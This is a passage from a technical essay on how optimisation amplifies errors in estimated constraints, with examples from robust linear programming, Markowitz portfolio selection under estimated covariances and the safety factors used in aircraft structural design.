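Constraint 372 of PILOT4 shows how such small errors can have large effects. It requires a weighted sum of 28 quantities to be at least 23.4. In the solution, 20 of them are zero, so errors in their coefficients have no effect. Of the other eight, one has a coefficient of exactly 1 and adds 104,958.3 to the sum, while seven have uncertain coefficients and together subtract 104,934.9. This leaves 23.4, so the constraint is active.

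If each uncertain coefficient can be wrong by 0.1%, the sum can fall by 104.9, from 23.4 to −81.5, which misses the constraint by about 450% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1%. The solution broke the constraint in half of the sets and missed it by more than 150% in 18% of them. The average miss was 125%, which is consistent with the printed coefficients if the average covers only the sets that broke the constraint.

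Their later survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), *Robust optimization*, gives the size of the errors in these results as 0.01% and states that the violation is "at most" 150% with probability 0.18. Both the 0.01% and the "at most" appear to be slips. With the coefficients printed in the survey, errors of 0.01% could cause a violation of at most 45%. The violation of 210,000% did occur with errors of 0.01%, so it must come from a different constraint in PILOT4.

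These percentages are large partly because the right-hand side is so small. A shortfall of 105 units is only 0.1% of the 105,000 units on either side of the balance, the same relative size as the errors in the coefficients. Ben-Tal and colleagues call such a solution practically meaningless, which is fair if the constraint represents a surplus that must exist, but less so if the planner can cheaply buy another 105 units.

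It is also unclear how well NETLIB represents linear programs in general. *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Numbers for Linear Optimization* (2002) classifies 72% of the library's problems as ill-conditioned, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the data can have very large effects. After preprocessing to simplify the problems, only 19% are. Some of the ill-conditioning therefore comes from how people formulated the problems. But conditioning and constraint violations are different measures, so we can't infer how many of the 13 bad cases preprocessing would fix.

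### Errors before and after solving

The solution broke constraint 372 in half of the random draws, as expected from the boundary effect. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski added the errors after solving, so the solver could not favour coefficients that happened to be too lenient. Their study therefore shows sensitivity at the boundary but not the selection effect. To test for selection, one would treat the library's data as the truth, add errors, solve with the altered data, and check the solution against the original data.

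In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict numbers in the constraints, solved the problem with the predictions, and then checked the solution against the true numbers. Two of their tasks were knapsack problems, in which the solver picks the most valuable set from 50 items without exceeding any of three capacities. The model predicted the items' weights in one task and the capacities in the other. The third task was to buy ore from ten suppliers as cheaply as possible while obtaining enough copper and zinc to make brass, and the model predicted the metal content of each supplier's ore.

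With the model trained only for accuracy, the solutions broke a true constraint in 33%, 60% and 53% of cases respectively. These rates could occur without a selection effect. If both metal requirements were active and their errors were independent and symmetric, the boundary effect alone would produce violations 75% of the time. In the knapsack tasks, the solver must take whole items, which usually leaves some capacity unused.

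Mandi and colleagues then trained the model with two penalties. One applies when the solver's choice breaks a true constraint, and the other when the predicted constraints rule out the truly best solution. With a weight of 0.8 out of 1 on avoiding violations, the rates fell to 6%, 4% and 18%, but the feasible solutions were further from the best possible value. The training works like a margin because it pushes the model's errors in the pessimistic direction. With all the weight on avoiding violations, the model could predict capacities so small that the solver would pack nothing.

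### A margin that depends on the solution

*Robust optimization* adds the margin to the constraint. The planner specifies a set of possible coefficients, called the *uncertainty set*, and requires the solution to satisfy the constraint for every member. The resulting problem is called the *robust counterpart* of the original.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski build the counterpart of a single inequality, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, from the mean and spread of its left-hand side. Suppose each coefficient aⱼ has an estimate āⱼ and an independent error with standard deviation σⱼ. For a given solution x:

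1. The nominal value of the left-hand side is ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ.
2. Its standard deviation is s(x) = √(σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ²).
3. The robust constraint is ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + Ω·s(x) ≤ b, where Ω is a safety multiple that the planner chooses.

If the errors are normal, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2). Setting the multiple Ω to 5.24 brings it below one in a million. This version is called *ellipsoidal* because the constraint is equivalent to requiring a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b for every set of coefficients in an ellipsoid around the estimates. Engineers use a similar multiple in reliability-based design.

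In the lorry example, suppose the volume per tonne has a standard deviation of 0.03 cubic metres for gravel and 0.2 for woodchip, and the haulier chooses Ω = 2. The robust volume constraint is

0.6x + 4y + 2√((0.03x)² + (0.2y)²) ≤ 65.

The best load is now about 16.5 tonnes of gravel and 12.5 of woodchip. It earns £340 instead of £346, a loss of 1.7%, and the chance of running out of space falls from 50% to 2.3%. The loss is small because the haulier can replace some woodchip with gravel, whose volume is more certain. This replacement shrinks the margin Ω·s(x) because the solution relies less on uncertain coefficients, whereas a constant margin would stay the same.

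Another version, the *interval* counterpart, assumes that every coefficient takes its worst value at once. If the error in aⱼ is at most δⱼ, the margin is δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ|. This margin guarantees feasibility within those bounds, but it is usually larger than necessary when there are many independent errors, because they partly cancel. With 100 equal terms whose errors are uniform between −1 and 1, the interval margin is 100, and the ellipsoidal margin with Ω = 5.24 is about 30. With fewer than ten such terms, the interval margin is smaller. For constraint 372 at the original solution, the interval margin is 105 and the ellipsoidal margin is 183, because one term accounts for about half of the possible error.

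Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in 2004, the *budget of uncertainty*. The planner chooses a number Γ and protects the constraint against any Γ coefficients taking their worst values at once. For a whole number Γ, the margin is the sum of the Γ largest terms δⱼ|xⱼ|. In constraint 372, the margin would be 54 for a budget of one coefficient, 78 for two and 105 for all seven. The robust problem is still a linear program.

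*Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Zhu and Bertsimas, 2025) bounds the probability of a violation under a budget of Γ. If p errors are independent, average zero and stay within their limits, this probability is at most exp(−Γ²/(2p)). For the bound to be below 1%, Γ must be about 3√p, which is 30 coefficients out of 100 or 96 out of 1,000. With ten uncertain coefficients, Γ is 9.6, which is almost as conservative as assuming the worst case for all ten.

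Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that, on the NETLIB problems, robust solutions designed for errors of up to 0.1% never lost more than 1% of the objective value. The interval and ellipsoidal versions gave similar results. The problems whose original solutions had failed badly evidently had other solutions that were almost as good and much less sensitive to errors.

### An antenna made of rings

Protecting against data errors worsens the objective more in another example from the Ben-Tal and Nemirovski survey, an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight to amplify each ring's signal, and the antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. The response must stay between 0.9 and 1 at angles of 77 to 90 degrees above the plane of the rings. The objective is to minimize the *sidelobe level*, the largest response between 0 and 70 degrees.

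The solver found weights with a sidelobe level of only 0.018. The formula for the response is exact, but real amplifiers can't apply the weights exactly. A 0.1% error in a weight has the same effect as a 0.1% error in every coefficient that multiplies it, so both the objective and the constraint are uncertain. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas for each size of error and compared the ordinary design with two robust designs, both made for errors of up to 0.1%.

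| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal robust | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval robust | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

With errors of 0.1%, the ordinary design also violated its constraint by as much as 1,338, when the response should have been between 0.9 and 1. The robust designs met the constraint with the same errors. With errors of 2%, the interval design still met it, and the ellipsoidal design violated it by at most 0.009.

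The ordinary design fails for the same reason as constraint 372. An error of 0.1% can change the response by at most 0.1% of the total size of the rings' contributions. To produce a sidelobe level of 536, the sizes of those contributions must have totalled more than 500,000, even though the contributions nearly cancelled. The errors are proportional to the weights, and the ordinary linear program doesn't penalize large weights that cancel, so the solver chose a design whose predicted response was very unreliable. The robust margin grows with the weights, which discourages such designs.

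With exact weights, the ellipsoidal design has a sidelobe level 3.6 times that of the ordinary one. This ratio overstates how much worse the ellipsoidal design is in practice, because no one could build an antenna that achieves the ordinary design's 0.018 unless its weights were far more accurate than 0.1%.

### Plans that adjust to events

A robust solution is guaranteed only for data inside the uncertainty set. Zhu and Bertsimas argue that data outside the set are more dangerous for *adaptive* plans, which specify in advance how decisions will respond to events. In their constructed example, a planner allocates renewable power between two uses in each of two periods. The forecast is 2 units per period, and the actual supply is 2 + u₁ in the first period and 2 + u₂ in the second. In the uncertainty set, |u₁| + |u₂| is at most 1. Using grid power to cover a shortfall is very expensive.

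A fixed plan can safely allocate only 1 unit per period, or 2 in total, because either period might lose 1 unit. An adaptive plan gives 1 unit to one use and 1 + u to the other, where u is that period's deviation from the forecast. Its total is 4 + u₁ + u₂, which is at least 3 inside the uncertainty set. But if supply in one period falls by more than 1 unit, the plan allocates a negative amount of power, which is impossible. The fixed plan avoids this because its allocations never change and the planner can import power to cover a shortage.

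Uncertainty did not originally affect the requirement that allocations not be negative. Making the allocation depend on u exposed this requirement to errors in the uncertainty set, which is a form of the extrapolation effect. Zhu and Bertsimas recommend larger uncertainty sets for constraints that must never fail. In their example, protecting the non-negativity requirement against losses of up to 2 units leads to a plan that gives each use 1 + u/2. This plan still guarantees 3 units for the original set, and it never produces a negative allocation because the forecast supply is 2 units and can't fall by more than that. The added protection doesn't lower the guarantee here, but the example doesn't show that the same would hold in larger problems.

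### Limits estimated from samples

A planner often has samples of past conditions rather than a range for each coefficient. In *Validating Optimization with Uncertain Constraints*, Lam and Qian (2019) consider a constraint on an average, which the planner estimates with a sample mean. The boundary effect makes a margin necessary, but they explain that the usual margins can be too large because many methods make every solution in the estimated feasible set safe, though the planner will use only one. For a linear constraint with 100 independent normal coefficients, an ellipsoid that contains 95% of possible outcomes requires a safety multiple of about 11, while satisfying the constraint with 95% probability at one fixed solution requires a multiple of only 1.6. Lam and Qian propose using part of the data to find solutions with various margins, and the rest to choose the best one that passes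 a feasibility test, with a correction for comparing several candidates.

The *scenario approach* handles the problem without an explicit margin. The planner draws N samples of the uncertain data and finds the best solution that satisfies the constraint in all of them. Suppose the haulier must cross a field whose firmness varies from day to day, and picks the heaviest load the field could have carried on all 99 sampled days, which is the lowest of the 99 capacities. The next day's capacity is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is the lowest, and the load too heavy, is 1 in 100.

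For a convex problem with d decision variables solved using N samples, the expected probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1). The bound follows from leaving out one of N + 1 samples at random. The solution based on the other N violates the omitted sample only if including that sample would change the solution. At most d of the N + 1 samples would change the solution in this way, and each sample is equally likely to be omitted.

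The argument requires the samples to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future conditions. The constraint must define a convex set for each sample, which rules out decisions restricted to whole numbers. The sampled problem must also always have a unique solution. If it may have no solution, a more general result in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2016) implies a slightly weaker bound of (d + 1)/(N + 1).

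With 999 samples, the bound is 1% for 10 variables and 10% for 100 variables. With 100 variables, the planner would need 9,999 samples to reduce it to 1%. The bound accounts for the planner having optimized on these samples, and it grows with d because a search with more variables can fit the samples more closely. It does not account for an error that all the samples share, such as one from a gauge that always overstates the field's firmness.

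Because d/(N + 1) is an average over possible sets of samples, an unlucky set can produce a worse solution. Calafiore gives a sample size that limits this risk. The probability of a violation exceeds ε with a chance of at most β if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With 10 variables, ε = 5% and β = one in a million, this requires 953 samples, and the expected violation probability is then at most about 1%.

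A planner may discard the most restrictive samples to improve the objective. This weakens the guarantee, but Calafiore gives a bound that accounts for the discarded samples. With 5 variables and 1,000 samples, the planner can discard up to 32, and the chance that the violation probability exceeds 10% is still at most one in a billion.

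## Investment portfolios chosen under an estimated risk limit

An investor dividing money among many assets usually wants a high return without too much risk, and must estimate both, often from past prices. The economist Harry Markowitz gave this problem its standard mathematical form in 1952. The investor puts a share wᵢ of the money, called a *weight*, into each asset i, and the weights add up to 1. A weight is negative if the investor sells the asset short, by selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The portfolio's expected return is the sum of wᵢμᵢ, where μᵢ is the expected return of asset i. Its variance is the sum of wᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ over all pairs of assets, where cᵢⱼ is the covariance of assets i and j (a measure of how their returns move together) and cᵢᵢ is the variance of asset i. The square root of the portfolio's variance is its *volatility*, the usual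 measure of risk.

Markowitz's problem has two forms:

- Minimize the variance, subject to an expected return of at least r.
- Maximize the expected return, subject to a variance of at most s².

Both forms lead to the same set of portfolios when the inputs are exact, but errors in the estimates affect them differently. The first form minimizes estimated variance subject to a required return, which the portfolio may fail to meet. The second form, which *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation* uses to describe Markowitz's approach, maximizes expected return subject to a limit on estimated variance. Because expected return is linear in the weights, the investor normally uses the whole risk allowance, so the portfolio breaks the limit if its variance is underestimated.

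An investor who limits a portfolio's estimated risk relies on a table of estimated covariances. Jagannathan and Ma (2002), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, point out that 500 stocks have about 125,000 distinct variances and covariances, while only about 900 months of returns existed for American stocks. That is fewer than four monthly returns per estimate.

### Michaud's charge of error maximization

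Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the major problem with Markowitz's method is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in the inputs. An optimizer gives too much weight to assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, and to assets whose volatilities or correlations the investor has underestimated. The first error is the optimizer's curse. The second is the selection effect in a constraint, since these assets seem to use less of the risk allowance than they do. Michaud warned that the results could be worse than giving every asset the same weight, but the abstract still calls optimization superior to many ad hoc techniques and suggests improving it with adjusted inputs and sensible constraints.

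*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an extreme example in which two assets each have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio has half of the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% and gets everything else right, the portfolio with the highest estimated return per unit of risk has a weight of 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second.

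This portfolio has a predicted return of 14.4% and a true return of 8%, the same as the equal split. Its volatility is 26% instead of 20%. The optimizer treats the two assets as near-perfect substitutes with different returns, so it buys as much as possible of the one with the higher predicted return and sells the other to fund the purchase. An error of one percentage point in an input therefore produces an error of more than six points in the portfolio's predicted return.

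### How far the estimated risk is too low

Errors in the covariances have a similar effect, and random matrix theory gives its size. El Karoui (2010), in *High-Dimensionality Effects in the Markowitz Problem and Other Quadratic Programs*, begins with a case where there is nothing to gain from optimizing. If 200 independent assets each have a true variance of 1, every combination whose squared weights add up to 1 also has a true variance of 1. But if the investor estimates the covariances from 500 observations, the one with the lowest estimated variance will appear to have a variance of only about (1 − √(200/500))², or 0.14.

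El Karoui analysed the least-variance problem with p assets and n observations. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and normally distributed, that p is smaller than n, and that the constraints are equalities, such as weights adding up to 1. If the investor knows the expected returns, the estimated variance of the chosen portfolio equals the true minimum variance multiplied by a random factor. With k constraints, that factor averages 1 − (p − k)/(n − 1), which is close to 1 − p/n when p and n are large. Estimating the expected returns as well lowers the estimated risk further.

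This result compares the estimate with the best possible portfolio, which the investor doesn't hold. The portfolio that the investor does hold is riskier, because its weights are based on the wrong covariances. Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén (2021), in *Is the empirical out-of-sample variance an informative risk measure*, proved that, for large p and n, its true variance is the lowest achievable variance divided by 1 − p/n. The gap between prediction and reality therefore contains the factor twice:

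estimated variance = (1 − p/n) × lowest achievable variance = (1 − p/n)² × true variance of the chosen portfolio.

*Random matrix theory and nested clustered portfolios on Mexican markets* (García-Medina and Rodríguez-Camejo, 2023) gives the same relation for a portfolio with a required return. Taking square roots gives a predicted volatility of 1 − p/n times the actual volatility.

El Karoui gives a realistic example with 100 assets and a year of daily data, or about 250 observations, so 1 − p/n is 0.6. If the optimizer's estimate of volatility is 10%, the best achievable portfolio has an actual volatility of 12.9%, and the one the investor holds has 16.7%. The table shows how this depends on the number of assets.

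| Assets, with 250 observations | Predicted volatility | Lowest achievable | Actual, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| 200 | 10% | 22.4% | 50% |

With more assets than observations, the optimizer can find portfolios whose estimated variance is exactly zero.

The boundary effect alone can't explain these gaps. Suppose an investor fixes the weights of 100 assets in advance and uses the same 250 observations only to estimate that portfolio's volatility. If returns are normal, the variance estimate is right on average, and the volatility estimate is typically off by about 4.5% in either direction. If the optimizer also chooses the weights from those observations, the estimated volatility is 40% below the true one, and it is too low almost every time. Both cases use the same data, so the difference comes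 from selection.

If the assumptions hold, a margin can bring the portfolio back within the limit. An investor with a volatility limit of 10% would set the optimizer's limit to 6%. But a margin doesn't correct the proportions of the assets. If the investor knows the expected returns and can keep part of the money in cash, the relation above implies that the corrected portfolio earns only √0.6, or 77%, of the return above cash achievable at that level of risk.

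Real returns fit the assumptions poorly. In El Karoui's *elliptical* models, each day's returns are multiplied by a random number that all the assets share, so some days are calm and on others every asset moves a lot. El Karoui found that risk is underestimated more in these models than with normal returns, and that two models with identical means and covariances can behave very differently. Bodnar and colleagues do not assume normality, but they do assume that returns are built from independent components, which rules out a shared multiplier. The figure of 16.7% is therefore probably optimistic for a real portfolio.

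Resampling the data does not reliably measure the size of the error. The *bootstrap*, a common resampling method, draws many artificial datasets from the original one to see how much an estimate varies. El Karoui showed that when the number of assets grows along with the number of observations, standard versions of the bootstrap generally misestimate the bias in this problem, even with unlimited data.

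### Why a wrong ban on short sales can reduce risk

Many investors forbid short sales. Portfolios chosen under this ban tended to turn out less risky than those chosen without it, although in theory the ban should increase risk. Most stocks rise and fall with the market, some more strongly than others. An investor can cancel out much of the market's movement by buying the stocks that react weakly and shorting those that react strongly, so the true least-variance portfolio often contains large short positions. Jagannathan and Ma explained why banning these positions tended to reduce risk anyway.

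If short sales are allowed, the least-variance portfolio balances the assets so that a small addition to any of them would raise the variance by the same amount. A stock with high covariances would raise it by more, so the optimizer cuts that stock's weight, below zero if necessary. If short sales are banned, the cut stops at zero, and the stock's contribution remains too high by some amount λ. Jagannathan and Ma proved that the same portfolio results from allowing short sales but first lowering the stock's covariance with every other stock by λ and its variance by 2λ. If two stocks are both held at zero, their covariance with each other falls by the sum of their λs.

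For example, suppose stock A has an estimated variance of 4, stock B has 9, and their estimated covariance is 5. The unrestricted solution puts 133% in A and −33% in B, with a predicted variance of 3.67. With short selling banned, the solution puts 100% in A, with a predicted variance of 4. B's covariance with that portfolio is 5 and A's is 4, so λ, the difference, is 1. If we lower the covariance between the stocks to 4 and B's variance to 7, the unrestricted solution also puts 100% in A.

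Whether the ban helps depends on the true covariance. If it is 5, the ban raises the portfolio's true variance from 3.67 to 4. If it is 4, the ban lowers the true variance from 4.56 to 4. Jagannathan and Ma argue that the highest estimated covariances are the most likely to be overestimates, so lowering them tends to bring them closer to the truth. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*, because it pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. A maximum weight per stock works in the opposite direction, raising covariances that seem too low. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang later corrected an error in the proofs for maximum weights, in *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*, but the propositions still hold.

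Jagannathan and Ma tested a ban on short positions using simulated stocks whose true least-variance portfolio contained short positions, so the ban excluded that portfolio. With 300 stocks and 360 months of data, the ban still reduced the portfolio's actual volatility by 25% to 26%. With unlimited data, it increased volatility by about 80%. For 300 stocks, the ban stopped helping at around 450 months of data.

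They also used real returns. Each April from 1968 to 1998, they drew 500 of the larger American stocks at random, estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months, and held the resulting portfolio for a year. The equally weighted portfolio had a volatility of 17.5%. The least-variance portfolio with a ban on short selling, calculated from the ordinary sample covariances, had a volatility of 12.4%. They could not calculate a corresponding figure without the ban, because the unrestricted problem has no unique solution with only 60 months of data on 500 stocks.

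### When the covariance estimate is good

The ban on short sales is a crude form of shrinkage, but investors can also shrink the covariances directly. Jagannathan and Ma tried an estimator developed by Olivier Ledoit, which averages the sample covariances with those from a simple model in which stocks are related only through the market. Portfolios chosen with this estimator had a volatility of 10.8% without the ban. Adding the ban raised it to 12.3%, about the same as with the unshrunk covariances, because with the better estimate the ban mostly prevented useful short sales.

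Zhao, Ledoit and Jiang (2021), in *Risk Reduction and Efficiency Increase in Large Portfolios*, found a larger adverse effect with a newer estimator, nonlinear shrinkage. This method starts from a set of uncorrelated portfolios that together account for all the estimated risk. The lowest variance estimates are too low and the highest are too high, so the method corrects each one by a different amount. Zhao and colleagues formed minimum-variance portfolios of the largest American stocks every 21 trading days from 1986 to 2018, using returns from the previous 1,250 days.

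| Stocks and covariance estimate | No limit on short sales | Short sales up to 50% of the portfolio | Short sales banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, sample | 10.8% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| 500, nonlinear shrinkage | 9.8% | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| 1,000, sample | 13.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| 1,000, nonlinear shrinkage | 8.8% | 9.1% | 11.0% |

With 1,000 stocks and the sample covariances, the ban reduced volatility from 13.5% to 10.9%. With nonlinear shrinkage, it raised volatility from 8.8% to 11.0%. With 500 stocks, p/n is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the ban did harm even with the sample covariances. A limit of 50% worked better than a ban in all four cases. Zhao and colleagues explain that such a limit has a single setting for the whole portfolio, whereas nonlinear shrinkage adjusts as many numbers as there are stocks.

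In these cases the investor knows the limit on short sales exactly. The limit reduces how much errors in the estimated covariances can affect the portfolio's estimated variance, without reducing the errors themselves. If no estimated covariance is wrong by more than δ, the estimated variance can't be wrong by more than δ times the square of the portfolio's *gross exposure*, the sum of its weights with minus signs ignored. If short sales are banned, gross exposure is 1 and the error is at most δ. The unrestricted portfolios of 1,000 stocks based on sample covariances had average short positions of 557%, which implies a gross exposure of about 12, so the error could be up to 147 times δ.

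### Constraints that create unmodelled risk

Exact constraints can also push a portfolio toward risks that its risk model leaves out. Professional managers often measure *active risk*, the volatility of the difference between the portfolio's return and an index's return. They predict it with a model that uses a limited number of common factors, such as industry or company size, and treats the rest of each stock's movement as independent of the rest of every other stock's.

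Handley (2014), in *Constraints in Quantitative Strategies*, summarizes a study of what happens when such a manager also faces limits on the weights. The researchers simulated a strategy that invested in small American companies from 1998 to 2010. The risk model's factors included the signals that the strategy used to predict returns and the sectors and industries to which it limited exposure. The only other constraints banned short sales and capped how far each stock's weight could deviate from its weight in the index. Actual active risk was 1.2 to 1.3 times the predicted level, although the predictions of total risk were unbiased. When the researchers added limits on trading and illiquid stocks, the ratio rose to as much as 1.4. They got similar results with large companies and a different version of the risk model.

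A ban on short sales can produce such a tilt because a manager can underweight a stock only by as much as its weight in the index. The limit is 5 percentage points for a company that makes up 5% of the index, but only 0.05 points for one that makes up 0.05%. The underweights are therefore concentrated in the largest companies. If these stocks share a source of risk that the model omits, the movements it leaves unexplained don't cancel as much as predicted. For 100 equal positions, a correlation of just 0.01 among these supposedly independent movements makes the true volatility they contribute 1.41 times the predicted one.

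More data on the modelled factors would not help, because the missing exposure isn't one of them. The researchers instead added a penalty on the exposures that the constraints create. In their tests, this reduced the bias to a statistically insignificant level and gave better returns at each level of risk. Two of the researchers worked for Axioma, the company that produced the risk model.

### Kritzman's defence and Michaud's reply

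In a 2006 paper, *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?*, the investment manager Mark Kritzman argued that Michaud's charge was hype. He repeats the argument in *Error Maximization*, a chapter of his book with William Kinlaw and David Turkington. They accept that optimizers give too much weight to assets with favourable errors, and that adding more assets usually makes the problem worse. But they argue that the harm is usually small, because small errors can change the weights a lot only when the assets are similar, and exchanging one asset for a similar one barely changes the portfolio's returns.

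In the two-asset example, this argument works if short sales are banned. Suppose the investor, misled by the estimate of 9%, puts everything into the first asset. The weights are as wrong as the ban allows, yet the expected return is still 8% and the volatility is 20.0% instead of 19.9%. Without the ban, the same estimation error raises volatility to 26%. Similarity between assets reduces the harm from mistakes as long as positions are limited, but it also leads an unrestricted optimizer to take enormous positions.

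Michaud (2019) replied with simulations based on Kritzman's own two examples. Each simulation generated 60 months of returns using Kritzman's inputs as the true values, optimized a portfolio using estimates from those months, and scored it with the true inputs. In the example with eight countries, whose expected returns were nearly identical, the best portfolio under the true inputs had a *Sharpe ratio* (the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) of 0.37, equal weights had 0.35, and the optimized portfolios averaged 0.30. The optimized portfolios also did worse than equal weights at all three of Kritzman's levels of risk aversion when scored by return minus a penalty for risk. In the other example, which had four indices with very different estimates, the optimized portfolios did about as well as equal weights.

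In the eight-country example, perfect information would have raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.02 over equal weights, and estimation error lowered it by 0.07. That loss is larger than the most the optimizer could have gained, though Kritzman may be right that it is tolerable. Michaud had a commercial interest in the question, since he was chief executive of New Frontier Advisors and the reply recommends "Michaud optimization" as a remedy. That method builds on his earlier proposal to optimize on many resampled datasets and average the resulting weights. The comparison with equal weights does not depend on whether the remedy works.

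Much of the disagreement is about where the expected returns come from. Michaud's simulations used returns estimated from 60 months of data. The trade publication Benefits Canada reports that Kritzman, Turkington and Sebastien Page later argued that optimization's apparent failures come largely from extrapolating returns from such short samples. They found that optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones out of sample when the inputs were deliberately simple and matched basic financial intuition.

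### The comparison with equal weights

Equal weighting is a demanding benchmark because it involves no estimates. DeMiguel and colleagues compared it with 14 optimization models, several of them designed to reduce estimation error, on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the models consistently beat equal weights on the Sharpe ratio, on a risk-adjusted measure of return, or on the amount of trading required. The least-variance portfolio without short sales had the best Sharpe ratios of the 14 models, but its advantage over equal weights was not statistically significant in any dataset.

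They also calculated how much data the basic Markowitz method would need to be expected to do better than equal weights. With figures typical of the American stock market, it needs more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, for 50 assets. Investors usually use 60 or 120 months. Equal weights are harder to beat with more assets because there is more to estimate and equal weights already spread the risk well.

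These results are compatible with those of Jagannathan and Ma, whose optimized portfolios had a volatility of 12.4%, against 17.5% for equal weights. Jagannathan and Ma chose portfolios to minimize risk and judged them by risk, which requires only the covariances, while most of the models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested also need expected returns, which are much harder to estimate. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a finding that, at moderate risk aversion, errors in expected returns do roughly ten times as much damage as comparable errors in variances. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) explains that, for this reason, researchers often study the least-variance portfolio to isolate the effect of errors in the covariances.

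Jagannathan and Ma used a dataset of 25 large stock portfolios to test the effect of banning short sales. The portfolio chosen to maximize the Sharpe ratio, based on past average returns, had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.06 without the ban and 0.45 with it. The minimum-variance portfolio, which ignored average returns, achieved 0.60 without the ban and 0.46 with it. Equal weights achieved 0.41. The ban helped the portfolio that relied on estimated returns but hurt the minimum-variance portfolio, whose covariances were easier to estimate because each of the 25 assets was itself a diversified portfolio.

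Optimization under extreme caution can also produce equal weights. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* describes a proof that the robust optimal portfolio approaches equal weights as an investor allows for larger and larger errors in the estimated distribution of returns.

Recent comparisons are more favourable to optimization but don't settle the question. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) tested 15 combinations of estimation method and objective on stocks that AI agents had selected. Eleven beat an equally weighted S&P 500 portfolio from November 2023 to April 2024, and ten did so over a longer period starting in October 2021. Those results depend on both the choice of stocks and the choice of weights. In a cleaner comparison, the main optimized portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than an equally weighted portfolio of the same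 AI-selected stocks, with a p-value of 0.062. This is weak evidence from two and a half years of data, and it is weaker still if the researchers chose that portfolio because it was among the best of the 15, since the p-value would not account for the choice.

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines when equal weights are good enough. Equal weights minimize the portfolio's variance exactly when every asset's covariances, including its own variance, add up to the same total. Each asset then contributes equally to the portfolio's risk, so moving money between assets cannot reduce it. Feng and colleagues built a method that blends equal and optimized weights, using a second period of data to set the proportions.

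They tested it not on stock portfolios but on a related problem, combining 13 forecasts of the American stock market's return over Treasury bills. The mathematics is the same, with forecast errors in place of returns. For forecasts one month ahead, from 1996 to 2019, the method relied almost entirely on equal weights. It predicted better than the historical average even when equal and optimized weights each did worse than that average. At horizons of one to two years, it moved toward the optimized weights, and versions of those weights that corrected for bias or favoured recent data gave the best forecasts. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, the method still did best one month ahead, but the gains were smaller.

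## Structures designed to a strength limit with a safety factor

The designer of an aircraft wing knows the objective, weight, almost exactly, but has to estimate whether the wing meets the constraint of not breaking. This means estimating both the loads the wing will meet and the load it can bear. Extra metal adds both strength and weight, so the lightest acceptable wing only just passes the strength check.

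The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) bases this check for large airliners on two loads. The *limit load* is the highest load expected in service, and the *ultimate load* is the limit load multiplied by a *safety factor*, normally 1.5. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

Engineers call any strength beyond that the *margin of safety*:

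margin of safety = strength ÷ ultimate load − 1.

A wing that breaks at 1.65 times limit load has a margin of safety of 10%, and one that breaks at exactly 1.5 has none. The safety factor is what earlier sections called the margin, and the margin of safety is any strength beyond that. A designer minimizing weight can't reduce the safety factor, because the rule makes it part of the constraint, but will remove the margin of safety wherever possible.

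### What the factor of 1.5 covers

The safety factor of 1.5 was not calculated from likely errors. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen's *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the factor was nominally 2.0 in the 1920s. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then, aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were already flying safely.

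Zipay and colleagues, who have long experience of structural design at NASA, list three things that the factor should cover:

- accidental loads above the limit load
- bending above the limit load that could endanger the structure
- parts that are within manufacturing tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed

They insist that the safety factor does not cover mistakes in the structural analysis, poor design, variation in the strength of materials or manufacturing errors, which engineers must control in other ways. By contrast, the reference article *Safety Factors* says that safety factors also compensate for poor materials and imperfect theories of failure.

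Surplus strength helps against both gusts and modelling errors, but the same surplus can't fully cover both at once. If the analysis overstates a wing's strength by 10%, the wing breaks at about 1.36 times limit load instead of 1.5. A gust that reaches 1.4 times limit load then destroys it, although a correctly analysed wing would survive.

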